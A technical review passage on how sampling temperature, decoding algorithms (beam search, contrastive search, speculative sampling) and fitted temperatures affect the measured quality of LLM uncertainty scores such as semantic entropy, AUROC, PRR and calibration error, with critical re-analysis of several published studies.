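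The gain on HotpotQA may have come from more varied samples. At the lowest temperatures, all the samples had the same meaning on 89% of the questions, and a score based on disagreement can't separate those questions from one another. At the highest, the share was 79%. More variety is less useful on AmbigQA, because a model that answers "6" once and "12" the next time to a question about the size of a jury may be right both times. But the diversity figures don't fully fit this explanation, since the share of AmbigQA questions with unanimous samples was highest at 0.5, the temperature with the best AUROC, and not at 0.3.

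The contrast is also weaker than it looks. Pawar and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice at their default temperature of 1.0. Between the two runs, the classifier's AUROC went from 0.60 to 0.66 on HotpotQA and from 0.55 to 0.46 on AmbigQA. Rerunning at the same temperature therefore changed the HotpotQA result almost as much as raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 did. The paper doesn't name the model used in the temperature sweep. If it was GPT-4.1-mini, the poor AmbigQA result at 1.2 is no worse than one of the two runs at 1.0. The high value at 0.5 is harder to explain as noise. However, the classifier was trained on fewer than 200 examples, and an AUROC below 0.5 suggests it learned little of use.

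On some of the other datasets, semantic entropy has a limitation that no temperature can remove. Pawar and colleagues group answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two summaries that differ in one figure have almost identical embeddings. On a set of synthetic financial summaries, all ten samples fell into one group for 99% of the summaries with errors, so their semantic entropy was zero. If the samples differ in the figures that matter, the remedy is a finer grouping method.

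### A higher AUROC with fewer right answers

In the sweeps by Hu and Huy, temperature could affect only the scores. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) also let temperature change the graded answer, and found by far the most regular effect.

The study uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure separately how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how readily the observer reports a signal. The second is called the criterion. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 would shift only the criterion and leave AUROC constant to within 0.016.

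Three models answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions once at each of seven temperatures, which makes 168,000 answers. The score was the log-probability of the answer divided by its length. AUROC rose with temperature for every model on both datasets. On TriviaQA the values were:

| Temperature | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned |
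|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.751 | 0.738 | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | 0.797 | 0.748 | 0.664 |
| 1.0 | 0.836 | 0.773 | 0.713 |
| 1.5 | 0.850 | 0.795 | 0.751 |
| 2.0 | 0.857 | 0.809 | 0.764 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.01, so noise cannot explain these increases. But accuracy fell as temperature rose in every case, and the base model dropped from 59.2% correct at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0. The increases in the table are therefore not enough reason to choose a temperature of 2.

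A small calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at a low temperature and its score has an AUROC of 0.75. At a higher temperature, unlikely tokens turn 20 of the right answers into wrong ones. These new errors have very low probabilities, so they all rank as more uncertain than every remaining right answer. If the 40 remaining right answers are typical of the original 60, the AUROC is now

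(40 × 0.75 + 20 × 1) / 60 = 0.83.

The score looks better because the model has made 20 extra errors that are easy to find. It is no better at finding the 40 original errors.

With the base model's real accuracies and its AUROC of 0.751 at temperature 0.1, the same formula predicts an AUROC of 0.85 at temperature 2.0. The measured value was 0.857. The real process is certainly messier, since some wrong answers become right and not every new error is easy to detect. Even so, easily detected new errors could account for nearly the whole rise. Cacioli attributes the rise to a wider spread of log-probabilities at high temperatures and likewise stresses that the model has not become more knowledgeable.

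A side experiment in the same study supports this reading. Cacioli measured the log-probabilities of fixed answers, without any sampling. Correct answers were easy to separate from wrong answers picked at random (1.7 to 3.4 standard deviations apart) but barely distinguishable from wrong answers the model had produced itself. Sequence probability is therefore useful for detecting answers that the model would rarely give, and a high temperature produces more of those.

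A hand check of 1,200 gradings found that the automatic grader used to measure accuracy had marked 30% of the correct answers wrong, often because they were wordy or used a name missing from the reference list. Cacioli argues that this error is the same at every temperature because the same questions produce the same wordy answers. This is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that temperature changes the answers. If answers are wordier at high temperatures, grading errors could account for part of the measured fall in accuracy and part of the rise in AUROC.

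Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, computed semantic entropy from ten samples for 1,810 clinical questions and ten open models. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had some of the lowest accuracies but the best AUROC, so a hospital choosing a model by AUROC alone would pick it. In obstetrics and gynaecology it was right only 51% of the time, yet no other model had a higher AUROC there.

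Even if an operator could filter out every wrong answer the base model gave at a temperature of 2.0, only 34% of the questions would have right answers. At 0.1, the model gets 59% right with no filter. Seifi and colleagues measured the share of questions answerable within a fixed error rate, which reflects the quality of both the answers and the uncertainty score. Using separate decoding settings for the answers and the score avoids this loss of accuracy.

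### Why some sweeps are flat and others steep

The range of temperatures tested explains part of the difference. In Cacioli's TriviaQA results, only about a third of the rise between 0.1 and 2.0 occurs between 0.5 and 1.0, for each of the three models. Testing only 0.5 and 1.0 would have shown gains of 0.025 to 0.049. Hu and colleagues covered an even narrower range, from 0.6 to 1.0.

The range of temperatures can't fully explain the difference, because semantic entropy changed by only 0.005 between the two ends of Hu's sweep. The rest is most likely due to how the researchers chose which answer to grade. Both studies used TriviaQA and instruction-tuned Llama models, but only Cacioli graded new answers at each temperature. The studies also used different scores, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. A direct test would grade both a fixed greedy answer and an answer sampled at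 the current temperature for each question, and compute the same score for both.

Instruction tuning should flatten the curve if it concentrates nearly all the probability on one token. The two Llama models in Cacioli's table fit this prediction: the curve rises by a total of 0.071 for the tuned version and 0.106 for the base version. But Mistral, which is also tuned, has the steepest curve of the three, with a rise of 0.144. One matched pair and one counterexample are weak evidence for a general rule.

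Hu's fine-tuned models also provide little evidence about the effect of temperature. When the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0, the AUROC of semantic entropy increased by 0.005 before fine-tuning and by 0.004 to 0.021 after it, depending on the fine-tuning method. The largest increase was with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but LoRA's results at temperature 1 had a standard deviation of 0.029 across seeds.

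Answer length ought to matter a great deal. Suppose the favourite token has a probability of 0.98 at every step at temperature 1, with a single alternative. The chance that a sample follows the favourite all the way through is:

| | 5 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.8% | 96% |
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 13% |

The same change in temperature leaves most short answers unchanged but alters most long ones. Many of those changes will affect only the wording, so semantic entropy should be less sensitive to temperature than a score based on exact strings. TriviaQA answers in Hu's study averaged seven tokens before fine-tuning and about five after, which may partly explain the flat curves. However, none of these sweeps varied answer length while keeping the questions the same, and the only set of long multi-part answers in Pawar's study has 30 questions.

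The way researchers collect and group the samples can also hide the effect of length. Testoni and Calixto grouped the clinical models' long answers only by which of four options the model chose, and they shuffled the options before each draw. A model whose choice depends on the order of the options will then choose different options across draws even under greedy decoding, much as the noisy images made answers vary without a higher temperature. Semantic entropy computed this way should depend less on temperature than the usual version.

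### What a sweep in an appendix can show

Researchers often add a temperature sweep to check whether their main result holds at other temperatures. Hu and colleagues compared the original model with versions fine-tuned by three methods, using four scores at three temperatures. All 36 comparisons favoured the fine-tuned model, which is good evidence that their main finding does not depend on sampling at temperature 1.

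The sweep is weaker evidence about any single comparison, because it ran each setting only once, which is not enough to detect a difference of less than 0.01. For degree of uncertainty at temperature 1, all three fine-tuned models scored higher than the original in the sweep. In the main experiments, which averaged three seeds, two of them scored slightly lower than the original, at 0.858 and 0.862 against 0.863.

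Picking the best temperature from such a sweep is even riskier. Suppose five temperatures are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, roughly what the confidence intervals for Pawar's 200-question datasets imply. On average, the highest measured AUROC will then be 0.06 too high, and the gap between the highest and lowest will be 0.12. Using the same questions at every temperature makes the errors less independent and the gap smaller. The selected temperature is also an oracle temperature, because it is chosen with the test labels.

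More seeds would reduce the noise, but using three at every temperature would have increased the number of sampled answers in Hu's sweep from about 60,000 to about 180,000 for the original model alone.

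## Experiments that compare decoding algorithms

The decoding algorithm can affect an uncertainty score both when the model generates the answer it delivers and when it generates the extra answers that some scores need. In published experiments, changing the algorithm for the delivered answer had small or inconsistent effects on discrimination. Using beam search for the extra answers gave more consistent gains, at least on questions with short answers.

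*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared deterministic algorithms for generating the delivered answer. The four tasks were TriviaQA, one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSum), German-to-English translation (WMT19) and 164 Python programming problems (HumanEval). The three main models had all gone through preference training, the family of methods that includes DPO. Hashimoto and colleagues computed each answer's sequence probability score and mean token entropy, and evaluated both scores by PRR, multiplied by 100.

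### How the algorithms choose an answer

Diverse beam search works like beam search but splits the partial answers into groups and penalises a group for resembling earlier ones. Contrastive search considers only the few most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × probability − α × similarity,

where similarity compares the model's internal representation of the token with those of all earlier tokens and keeps the highest match. A larger α discourages repetition more strongly. Contrastive decoding runs a much smaller "amateur" model alongside the main one and favours tokens with a high logit in the main model and a low one in the amateur.

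In theory, beam search should approximate the sequence probability score better than greedy decoding does, because it usually finds a more probable answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) defines that score as the negative log-probability of the most probable answer, hence the name "maximum sequence probability". No program can check every possible answer, so researchers use the greedy answer as an approximation. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) reports that this approximation outperformed more compute-intensive methods based on several samples, and that replacing the greedy answer with a sampled one can make it worse.

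### Small differences in the averages

The results of Hashimoto and colleagues do not support that expectation. These are the average PRRs of the sequence probability score:

| Algorithm | Llama2-7B-Chat, as printed | Llama2-7B-Chat, recalculated | Llama3-8B-RLHF | Zephyr-7B-β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.95 | 24.60 | 23.60 | 30.45 |
| Contrastive search | 21.55 | 24.47 | 24.01 | 31.43 |
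| Beam search | 18.65 | 23.54 | 13.96 | 26.53 |
| Diverse beam search | 21.51 | 15.94 | 12.81 | 23.89 |
| Contrastive decoding | 21.47 | 24.09 | −19.07 | not tested |

Each average covers seven results, because the study grades summaries by two quality measures and translations by three. Contrastive search has the highest printed average for every model, but always leads greedy decoding by less than one point. For Llama2-7B-Chat, the printed averages don't match the seven results, and greedy decoding is slightly ahead when the averages are recalculated.

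Leads this small could easily be noise. With only 164 programming problems, the PRR on code has a standard deviation of 5 to 10 points, enough to move an average of seven results by about one point. Leaving out code shrinks the lead of contrastive search on Llama3-8B-RLHF from 0.41 to 0.08. On Zephyr, the lead grows from 0.98 to 1.17, mostly because of one translation measure.

Contrastive search also had the advantage of tuning, whereas greedy decoding has nothing to tune. Hashimoto and colleagues tried three values of α and used the best one for each model, dataset and quality measure. This inflates the results, just as picking the best temperature from a sweep does. It could raise scores by up to about 7 points on code, or one point on the overall average, which is enough to account for the leads in the table.

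In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much tuning decoding settings for each dataset affects answer quality, but they did not measure its effect on uncertainty scores. They expressed each result as a percentage of the best any algorithm achieved on that dataset. On the base model Llama2-7B, using one temperature for all datasets instead of the best one for each lowered temperature sampling's score by 11.59 points. Using the same settings for all datasets lowered contrastive decoding's score by 9.42 points. On the chat version of the model, the scores fell by only 3.90 and 3.35 points, probably because that model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. *Decoding Decoded* (2025) likewise found that the best settings for open-ended text vary across models and tasks.

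Hashimoto and colleagues found a much larger lead on Llama2-13B-Chat, where contrastive search averaged 41.05 and greedy decoding 30.22. Code accounts for 62% of that gap. Beam search also beat greedy decoding on this model, averaging 35.19. On the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, contrastive search's lead was again below one point.

### Reversals between tasks

The averages hide large changes in opposite directions. Each cell below gives the PRR for greedy decoding first and then for beam search:

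| Task and quality measure | Llama2-7B-Chat | Llama3-8B-RLHF | Zephyr-7B-β |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, word overlap | 63.0 / 63.6 | 20.8 / 22.9 | 64.9 / 53.3 |
| Summaries, word overlap | 14.4 / 14.1 | 15.2 / 38.3 | 11.8 / 10.5 |
| Translation, Comet | 46.5 / 52.9 | 82.3 / 48.1 | 81.7 / 80.9 |
| Code, tests passed | −11.0 / −24.5 | −30.8 / −38.9 | −27.4 / −35.4 |

On Llama3-8B-RLHF, beam search raised the PRR by 23 points on summaries but lowered it by 34 on translations graded by Comet, a trained model. On Llama2-7B-Chat, it raised the same translation measure. An operator who picked an algorithm from results on one task or model could easily pick a bad one for another.

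The negative values on code mean that programs the model considered more probable tended to fail more often. Length may contribute, since a program that stops too early looks more certain. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because mean token entropy, which is averaged over tokens, also has a negative PRR on code for all three models under greedy decoding. This greedy result is close enough to zero to be noise for Llama2-7B-Chat, but it is more than three standard deviations below zero for the other two models. With diverse beam search, Llama3-8B-RLHF had a PRR of +26.0 for sequence probability but −39.8 for mean token entropy.

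Some of the reversals may come from how the software computed the scores. The sequence probability score is a negative log-probability, and beam search looks for probable answers, so its score should normally be lower than that of greedy decoding. On TriviaQA it was 2.6 to 3 times as high on average. Longer answers could explain this, but they could not explain the scores of some other algorithms. Diverse beam search averaged between 1,471 and 2,249 on the same questions, which would give a typical answer a probability below e^−1000. SLED, which adjusts the final logits using earlier layers of the model, averaged −1,721 on Llama2-7B-Chat, but a negative log-probability cannot be below zero. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that scores from such altered distributions may not separate good outputs from bad ones. Their experiment therefore mixes the effect of choosing different text with the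 effect of scoring it differently. Rescoring every finished text with the model's unmodified probabilities would separate the two effects.

Contrastive decoding improved discrimination but made the answers worse, as also happened in the temperature sweeps. On translations by Llama2-7B-Chat, graded for factual consistency, switching from greedy to contrastive decoding raised the PRR from 19.0 to 50.4 but lowered average quality from 77.7 to 62.3 out of 100. Some of the extra bad translations were probably easy to detect.

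### Does less repetition explain the results?

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that contrastive search does well because it avoids repetition, which can make a model overconfident by giving high probability to phrases that have already appeared several times. To check, they measured the share of distinct words and word pairs in each output. Contrastive search produced the most varied text overall.

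The averages across algorithms give the idea some support. For Llama3-8B-RLHF, the five algorithms in the table of averages rank in the same order by PRR as by the share of distinct single words. The sizes of the differences match less well. Moving from greedy decoding to beam search lowered the share by only 0.005 but lowered PRR by 9.6 points, whereas moving from greedy decoding to contrastive search raised the share by 0.05 and PRR by 0.4 points.

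On individual tasks, more varied text did not always come with a higher PRR. On translations by Llama2-7B-Chat, contrastive search produced more varied text than greedy decoding but had a lower PRR on two of the three quality measures. Contrastive decoding produced less varied text and had the highest PRR on all three. Less repetition may help in some cases, particularly with long outputs, but these measurements don't establish that it causes a higher PRR.

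### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

The same study compared versions of Llama3-8B after supervised fine-tuning alone, after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and after DPO. Beam search had a better PRR in more cases after supervised fine-tuning than after RLHF. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the difference to RLHF making the model's probabilities overconfident, which lets beam search find bad answers that look very certain.

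Overconfidence did not always lower the PRR. RLHF reduced the PRR on TriviaQA but tended to raise it on translation. DPO improved the PRR in fewer cases than RLHF and did not raise it on translation with greedy decoding or contrastive search. One proposed reason is that DPO concentrates probability on the most likely token, which would leave less information in the rest of the distribution.

The TriviaQA result is hard to interpret because the quality measure is word overlap with a short reference answer. With greedy decoding, the average overlap was 53 out of 100 for the fine-tuned model and 6 for the RLHF model. RLHF is unlikely to have removed that much knowledge. The RLHF model more likely answered in full sentences, which lowers the overlap even when the fact is right. The sequence probability score also rises with answer length, so on this task the PRR may partly measure how well the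 score detects long answers.

### Beam search for the extra answers

Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, always graded the greedy answer and changed only the ten candidates they compared it with. Their simplest score, called dissimilarity, is the average difference in meaning between the greedy answer and the candidates. Random sampling often produces repeats. When answers have two to four tokens, 30–50% of samples duplicate an earlier one. Beam search returns ten different answers, and the score weights each by its probability so that unlikely ones don't count too much.

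On six question-answering datasets, this raised the average PRR of dissimilarity for all six models:

| Model | Random sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.327 | 0.355 |

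Each value has a reported uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.07, so several of these gains would not be convincing alone. But four related scores also improved or stayed level on every model.

Using beam search also avoids having to choose a temperature. In a smaller test with 500 questions from each of two datasets, Fadeeva and colleagues compared beam search with sampling at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7. Beam search beat sampling at the best temperature in all 12 combinations of score, model and dataset. For dissimilarity with Gemma on TriviaQA, the PRR was 0.771 with beam search and 0.742 with sampling at the best temperature, 1.0. An operator still has to choose the number of beams, but three to five were enough for a high PRR in a test on TriviaQA.

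The gain disappears when answers reach about seven tokens. At that length, sampling produces fewer duplicates and ten beams cover less of what the model might write. The method also needs the answers' probabilities, which some providers don't return.

Fadeeva and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee, but its proof contains an error. Let m be the total probability of the M beam candidates, and Δ the gap in average dissimilarity between answers inside and outside the beam. The beam estimate differs from the true value by (1 − m)Δ. The average squared error of random sampling is σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of dissimilarity. They conclude that beam search is always more accurate than random sampling if m exceeds 1 − 1/(2√M), or 84% for ten candidates. That step assumes the largest possible σ, but the guarantee has to hold even for the smallest.

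Suppose the beam holds 85% of the probability, all its answers agree with the delivered one, and every other answer disagrees completely. The true dissimilarity is 0.15 and the beam estimate is zero, so its error is 0.15, while ten random samples have a typical error of only 0.11. Since σ² is at least m(1 − m)Δ², where m is the beam's share of the probability, beam search is guaranteed a smaller error than M random samples only if m is above M/(M + 1), or 91% for ten samples. Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met even the 84% condition, so the case for beam search depends on the experiments.

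Semantic entropy also improved with beam candidates. On the base version of Gemma, its average PRR rose from 0.401 to 0.472. Some of the gain may come from a change in the formula, because the sampled version averages −log p(c) equally over groups of outputs with the same meaning, while the beam version weights each group by its probability.

### Top-p, top-k and min-p

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) computed semantic entropy from five runs of each decoding method. Sampling at temperature 0.7, with a top-k of 50 or with a top-p of 0.9 gave a higher AUROC than greedy decoding or beam search. But greedy decoding and beam search are deterministic, so they give the same answer on every run and their semantic entropy is always zero. Fadeeva and colleagues avoided this problem by using the ten different candidates from a single beam search.

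In a small test on Llama2-7B-Chat, Hashimoto and colleagues found that sampling made little difference to scores computed from a single answer. Without the summaries, sequence probability had an average PRR of 31.24 with greedy decoding, 30.76 with temperature sampling and 30.98 with top-p. None of these studies tested min-p, which removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

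"Top-k" can also refer to the number of token probabilities that the software records. Pawar and colleagues varied this number from one to five for their error detectors, and most of the improvement came from recording two or three instead of one. Varying this number changes only the information available to the detector, not the sampled text.

### Chain-of-thought decoding

Chain-of-thought decoding starts a separate answer from each of the most likely first tokens, in the hope that some will contain useful reasoning. In *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025) used ten branches with an instruction-tuned Llama model at temperature 0.4. On 500 questions about supplied passages, the method raised average semantic entropy from 0.41 with ordinary sampling to 1.53, and the number of different meanings among ten answers from 1.9 to 5.1.

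Much of this variety comes from the method itself. Even if the model gives one first token a probability of 99%, nine of the ten branches start from tokens that share the remaining 1%. An operator who chose a cut-off of 1.0 under ordinary sampling would probably send most questions to staff after switching to chain-of-thought decoding.

Higher entropy did not always come with worse results. On the programming problems, semantic entropy rose from 0.55 to 0.71 while the success rate with two attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Foodeei and colleagues report no AUROC or PRR, so their results don't show whether semantic entropy still ranks wrong answers above right ones.

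### Should speculative sampling change anything?

Speculative sampling speeds up text generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in parallel. If a proposed token has probability p under the large model and q under the draft model, the algorithm accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, with probability proportional to p − q.

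Suppose the large model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the draft model gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Accepted proposals produce Canberra 50% of the time, Sydney 24% and Melbourne 9%. The remaining 17% of proposals are rejected and replaced with Canberra, which raises its total to 67%. The final distribution matches the large model's exactly, so uncertainty scores should not change on average if the settings are equal.

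Foodeei and colleagues nevertheless report differences on 500 news summaries. Average semantic entropy was 1.01 with ordinary sampling and 1.10 with speculative sampling, a gap that noise could explain. Their token-probability measure, predictive entropy, fell from 0.386 to 0.307, a drop of about six standard errors. The most likely cause is a difference in set-up, since their ordinary sampler used a top-p of 0.9, a length penalty and a ban on repeated three-word phrases, but they list none of these for the speculative sampler. Their description of the acceptance test also omits the random draw that makes speculative sampling exact.

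Rounding errors can alter individual answers even in a correct implementation. *FACT* (2026) found that speculative and ordinary decoding agreed at all 52,224 tested positions in 32-bit arithmetic. In the less precise 16-bit format bfloat16, they disagreed at 128 of 12,800 positions, always where the top two tokens were nearly tied. One changed token can alter everything after it. In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) got identical full answers from one system for only 45% of 1,190 prompts in bfloat16. But *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) detected no difference between the overall token distributions in about 9,200 tokens from each method at temperature 1. If scores shift after an operator turns on speculative sampling, the operator should therefore first check whether the temperature, truncation or penalties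 have changed.

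## Tuning experiments: fitting the temperature on labelled examples

An operator with labelled examples from the task can fit the temperature to them instead of using a fixed value of 0.5 or 1.0. In the most detailed test so far, fitting sharply reduced calibration error on two of three datasets, but AUROC was usually only slightly higher than with the better of the two fixed values. A fitted temperature can also fail on data unlike the examples used to fit it, sometimes so badly that leaving the temperature unadjusted would have been better.

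### From reference answers to a temperature

The usual method picks the temperature that makes the reference answers most probable. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, describe it for answers of one token, and it extends to longer answers as follows:

1. Feed the model a question followed by its reference answer, and record the logits at each token of that answer. The model generates nothing.
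2. Apply a candidate temperature and take the negative logarithm of the reference token's probability.
3. Average this over all the reference tokens. The result is the negative log-likelihood.
4. Change the temperature to lower the average, usually by gradient descent, and leave the model's weights alone.

Suppose ten questions have three options each, and the model's logits are always 2, 1 and 0, as in the Canberra example. The top option is right five times, the middle one three times and the bottom one twice. At temperature 1, the model gives the options 67%, 24% and 9%, which is overconfident, and the negative log-likelihood is 1.11. The negative log-likelihood is lowest, at 1.03, when the temperature is about 2.15 and the probabilities are 49%, 31% and 19%.

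The slope of the loss with respect to 1/T shows where the minimum lies. It is the average over reference tokens of

Σⱼ p(j) zⱼ − z(reference),

where p(j) is the probability of token j at temperature T. At the best temperature, the average logit of the reference tokens therefore equals the average logit under the model's own probabilities. Both are 1.3 in the example.

### Why this does not maximise AUROC

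All ten questions in the example have the same logits, so they have the same entropy at every temperature. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 0.5 even though the loss, which depends on the size of the probabilities, has a clear minimum.

The two goals can also require different temperatures. If the probabilities of questions A and B from the theory section are correct at temperature 1, the expected loss is lowest at that temperature, but entropy ranks the questions correctly at temperatures below 0.73.

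The loss also depends on wording, because it is computed token by token on one reference text, while semantic entropy depends on the meanings of answers that the model samples. If the reference is "Paris" and the model strongly prefers to write "It's Paris", the difference in phrasing increases the loss and pushes the fitted temperature up. Lamb and colleagues reduced this problem by putting worked examples in the prompt, which encouraged the model to give bare answers.

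### How Lamb and colleagues fitted it

Lamb and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Ministral (8 billion, called Mistral below). The datasets were TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD. Each SQuAD question comes with a passage that contains the answer. For each dataset, they fitted the temperature on about 60,000 questions, chose the remaining settings on 2,000 and tested on another 2,000. They repeated the fitting and testing four times.

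They tried two losses, negative log-likelihood and selective smoothing. Selective smoothing uses negative log-likelihood where the model's top token is correct and pushes the probabilities towards uniform where it is wrong. They picked the loss and its settings by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

They made this choice separately for seven measures of confidence, each of which assigns a number to every meaning among ten sampled answers. Two of the measures come from the two versions of semantic entropy, which weight each group of answers that share a meaning by either its count or the sum of its length-normalised probabilities. Of the five new measures, one averages those probabilities instead of adding them, three combine counts with probabilities, and one penalises groups whose probability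 is spread evenly over many answers. The semantic entropy of a question is the entropy of whichever measure is in use.

Minimizing negative log-likelihood alone would give one temperature per model and dataset, because it doesn't depend on the confidence measure. The fitted temperatures for Llama on TriviaQA are 1.21, 1.26 and 1.63, depending on the measure. Selective smoothing must therefore have produced at least some of them, so the results don't show the effect of the standard fit alone.

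The fitted temperature also controlled sampling, so the count-based results test the effect of sampling temperature. For the probability-based measures, sampling and scoring temperature changed together.

### What fitting gained

These are the AUROC values of count-based semantic entropy for Qwen, with the greedy answer as the one to grade:

| Dataset | T = 1.0 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T | Platt scaling | Per-token temperatures |
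|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 | 0.745 | 0.740 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.653 | 0.575 |

The fitted temperature is best in every row, but it beats the better fixed temperature by only 0.016 on TriviaQA and 0.009 on Natural Questions. The gain on SQuAD is larger, at 0.054, but Qwen answers about 94% of those questions correctly, so the test set has only about 110 wrong answers. An AUROC based on so few wrong answers has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. Lamb and colleagues report much smaller errors, at most 0.007 in this comparison, but these reflect repeated runs on the same questions and not the choice of questions.

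Other measures did worse with the fitted temperature on Natural Questions. The AUROC of the measure that adds up probabilities was 0.745 at temperature 0.5 and 0.737 at the fitted temperature. The fitted temperature beat 0.5 on only two of the seven measures for this dataset. For Mistral on the same dataset, the AUROC of count-based confidence was 0.748 at 0.5 and 0.728 after fitting.

Lamb and colleagues also recommend returning an answer from the most confident group instead of the greedy answer, arguing that the score and the answer should come from the same distribution. The change generally raised AUROC. For Qwen on SQuAD, the AUROC of the count-based measure after fitting rose from 0.707 to 0.780. But the change also alters which answers count as errors, as in the temperature sweeps that graded new answers at each setting. The grading is also more lenient, because they accept the group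 if any of up to four answers drawn from it is right. The higher AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the score is better at finding errors. With two of the measures, choosing the answer this way lowered accuracy on Natural Questions before any answer was rejected.

The effect on calibration was larger. The table gives the calibration error of the count-based measure, computed with the same number of answers in each bin:

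| Dataset and model | T = 1.0 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T | Value of fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 1.80 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 1.18 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 2.41 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 1.70 |
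| SQuAD, Llama | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.38 |
| SQuAD, Qwen | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1.75 |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 1.09 |

On Natural Questions, fitting cut the error by at least a third compared with the better fixed temperature. On SQuAD, where all three models were already well calibrated, fitting improved ranking but made calibration worse for every model, though only slightly in some cases. The selection step could not prevent this because it compared fitted temperatures only with one another, not with the unadjusted model.

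The fitted temperatures range from 1.00 to 2.41 across all models, datasets and measures. None is below 1, which suggests that these instruction-tuned models are overconfident, unlike the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be calibrated at temperature 1.

### A possible mix-up between 0.5 and 1.0

The fitted values are hard to reconcile with the results for the two fixed temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0, Qwen gets about a third of Natural Questions right and has a calibration error of 0.487. With accuracy that low, underconfidence could account for at most about 0.33 of the error, so the rest must be overconfidence. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 should make the samples agree more often, which would raise confidence further and make the overconfidence worse. Instead the error falls to 0.319, and it falls again when the temperature is raised to the fitted value of 2.41.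 Lamb and colleagues do not explain this.

Mistral's results on TriviaQA are a more direct check. The fitted temperature was 1.00 for five of the seven measures, so their fitted results should match those at 1.0. But for four of these five, the fitted calibration error and AUROC are both within 0.002 of the results labelled 0.5. Such close agreement is hard to explain, because the results at 0.5 and 1.0 are far apart on the count-based measure.

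The simplest explanation is that the results for temperatures 0.5 and 1.0 were swapped. Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA would then rise with temperature, from 0.755 at 0.5 to 0.833 at 1.0 and 0.849 at 1.80, while its calibration error fell, as expected for an overconfident model whose samples are too similar. The fifth Mistral measure doesn't fit this explanation, and only a rerun with the published code could show whether the results were swapped. The comparison between fitting and the better fixed value holds whether or not they were, but these experiments are poor evidence that 0.5 beats 1.0.

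### One number against many

Lamb and colleagues compared the single temperature with two more flexible corrections. Platt scaling, in the form they used, multiplies each token's logit by a factor and adds a constant, both specific to that token, so a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens requires fitting 262,144 numbers. Adaptive temperature scaling, which Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, uses a small transformer to predict a separate temperature for each token of the answer.

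The reason given for Platt scaling's failure is that it can reorder tokens. If Canberra has a logit of 2 and Sydney a logit of 1, adding 1.5 to Sydney's logit puts Sydney first, and the same constant is added in every question where Sydney is a candidate. A single temperature never changes which token is most probable.

Per-token temperatures don't change the ranking of tokens at each position, but the network that predicts the temperatures has millions of parameters. Function words and punctuation far outnumber the tokens that carry the answer, so the network can reduce its loss by adjusting the temperature on those. Lamb and colleagues report that the network's training loss often came close to zero. A single temperature had a higher training loss but gave better uncertainty scores, since the same value has to fit all tokens.

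This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by leaving the filler tokens out of the loss. Training may also have contributed, because they tried one learning rate per method, and the rate for the two flexible methods was a tenth of the rate for the single temperature. Platt scaling's AUROC for Qwen is within 0.004 of the T = 0.5 column on all three datasets. If the columns are swapped, that column is the unmodified model, and Platt scaling learned almost nothing. The comparison would then show that a single number is easier to fit, but it would give little evidence about whether flexibility does harm.

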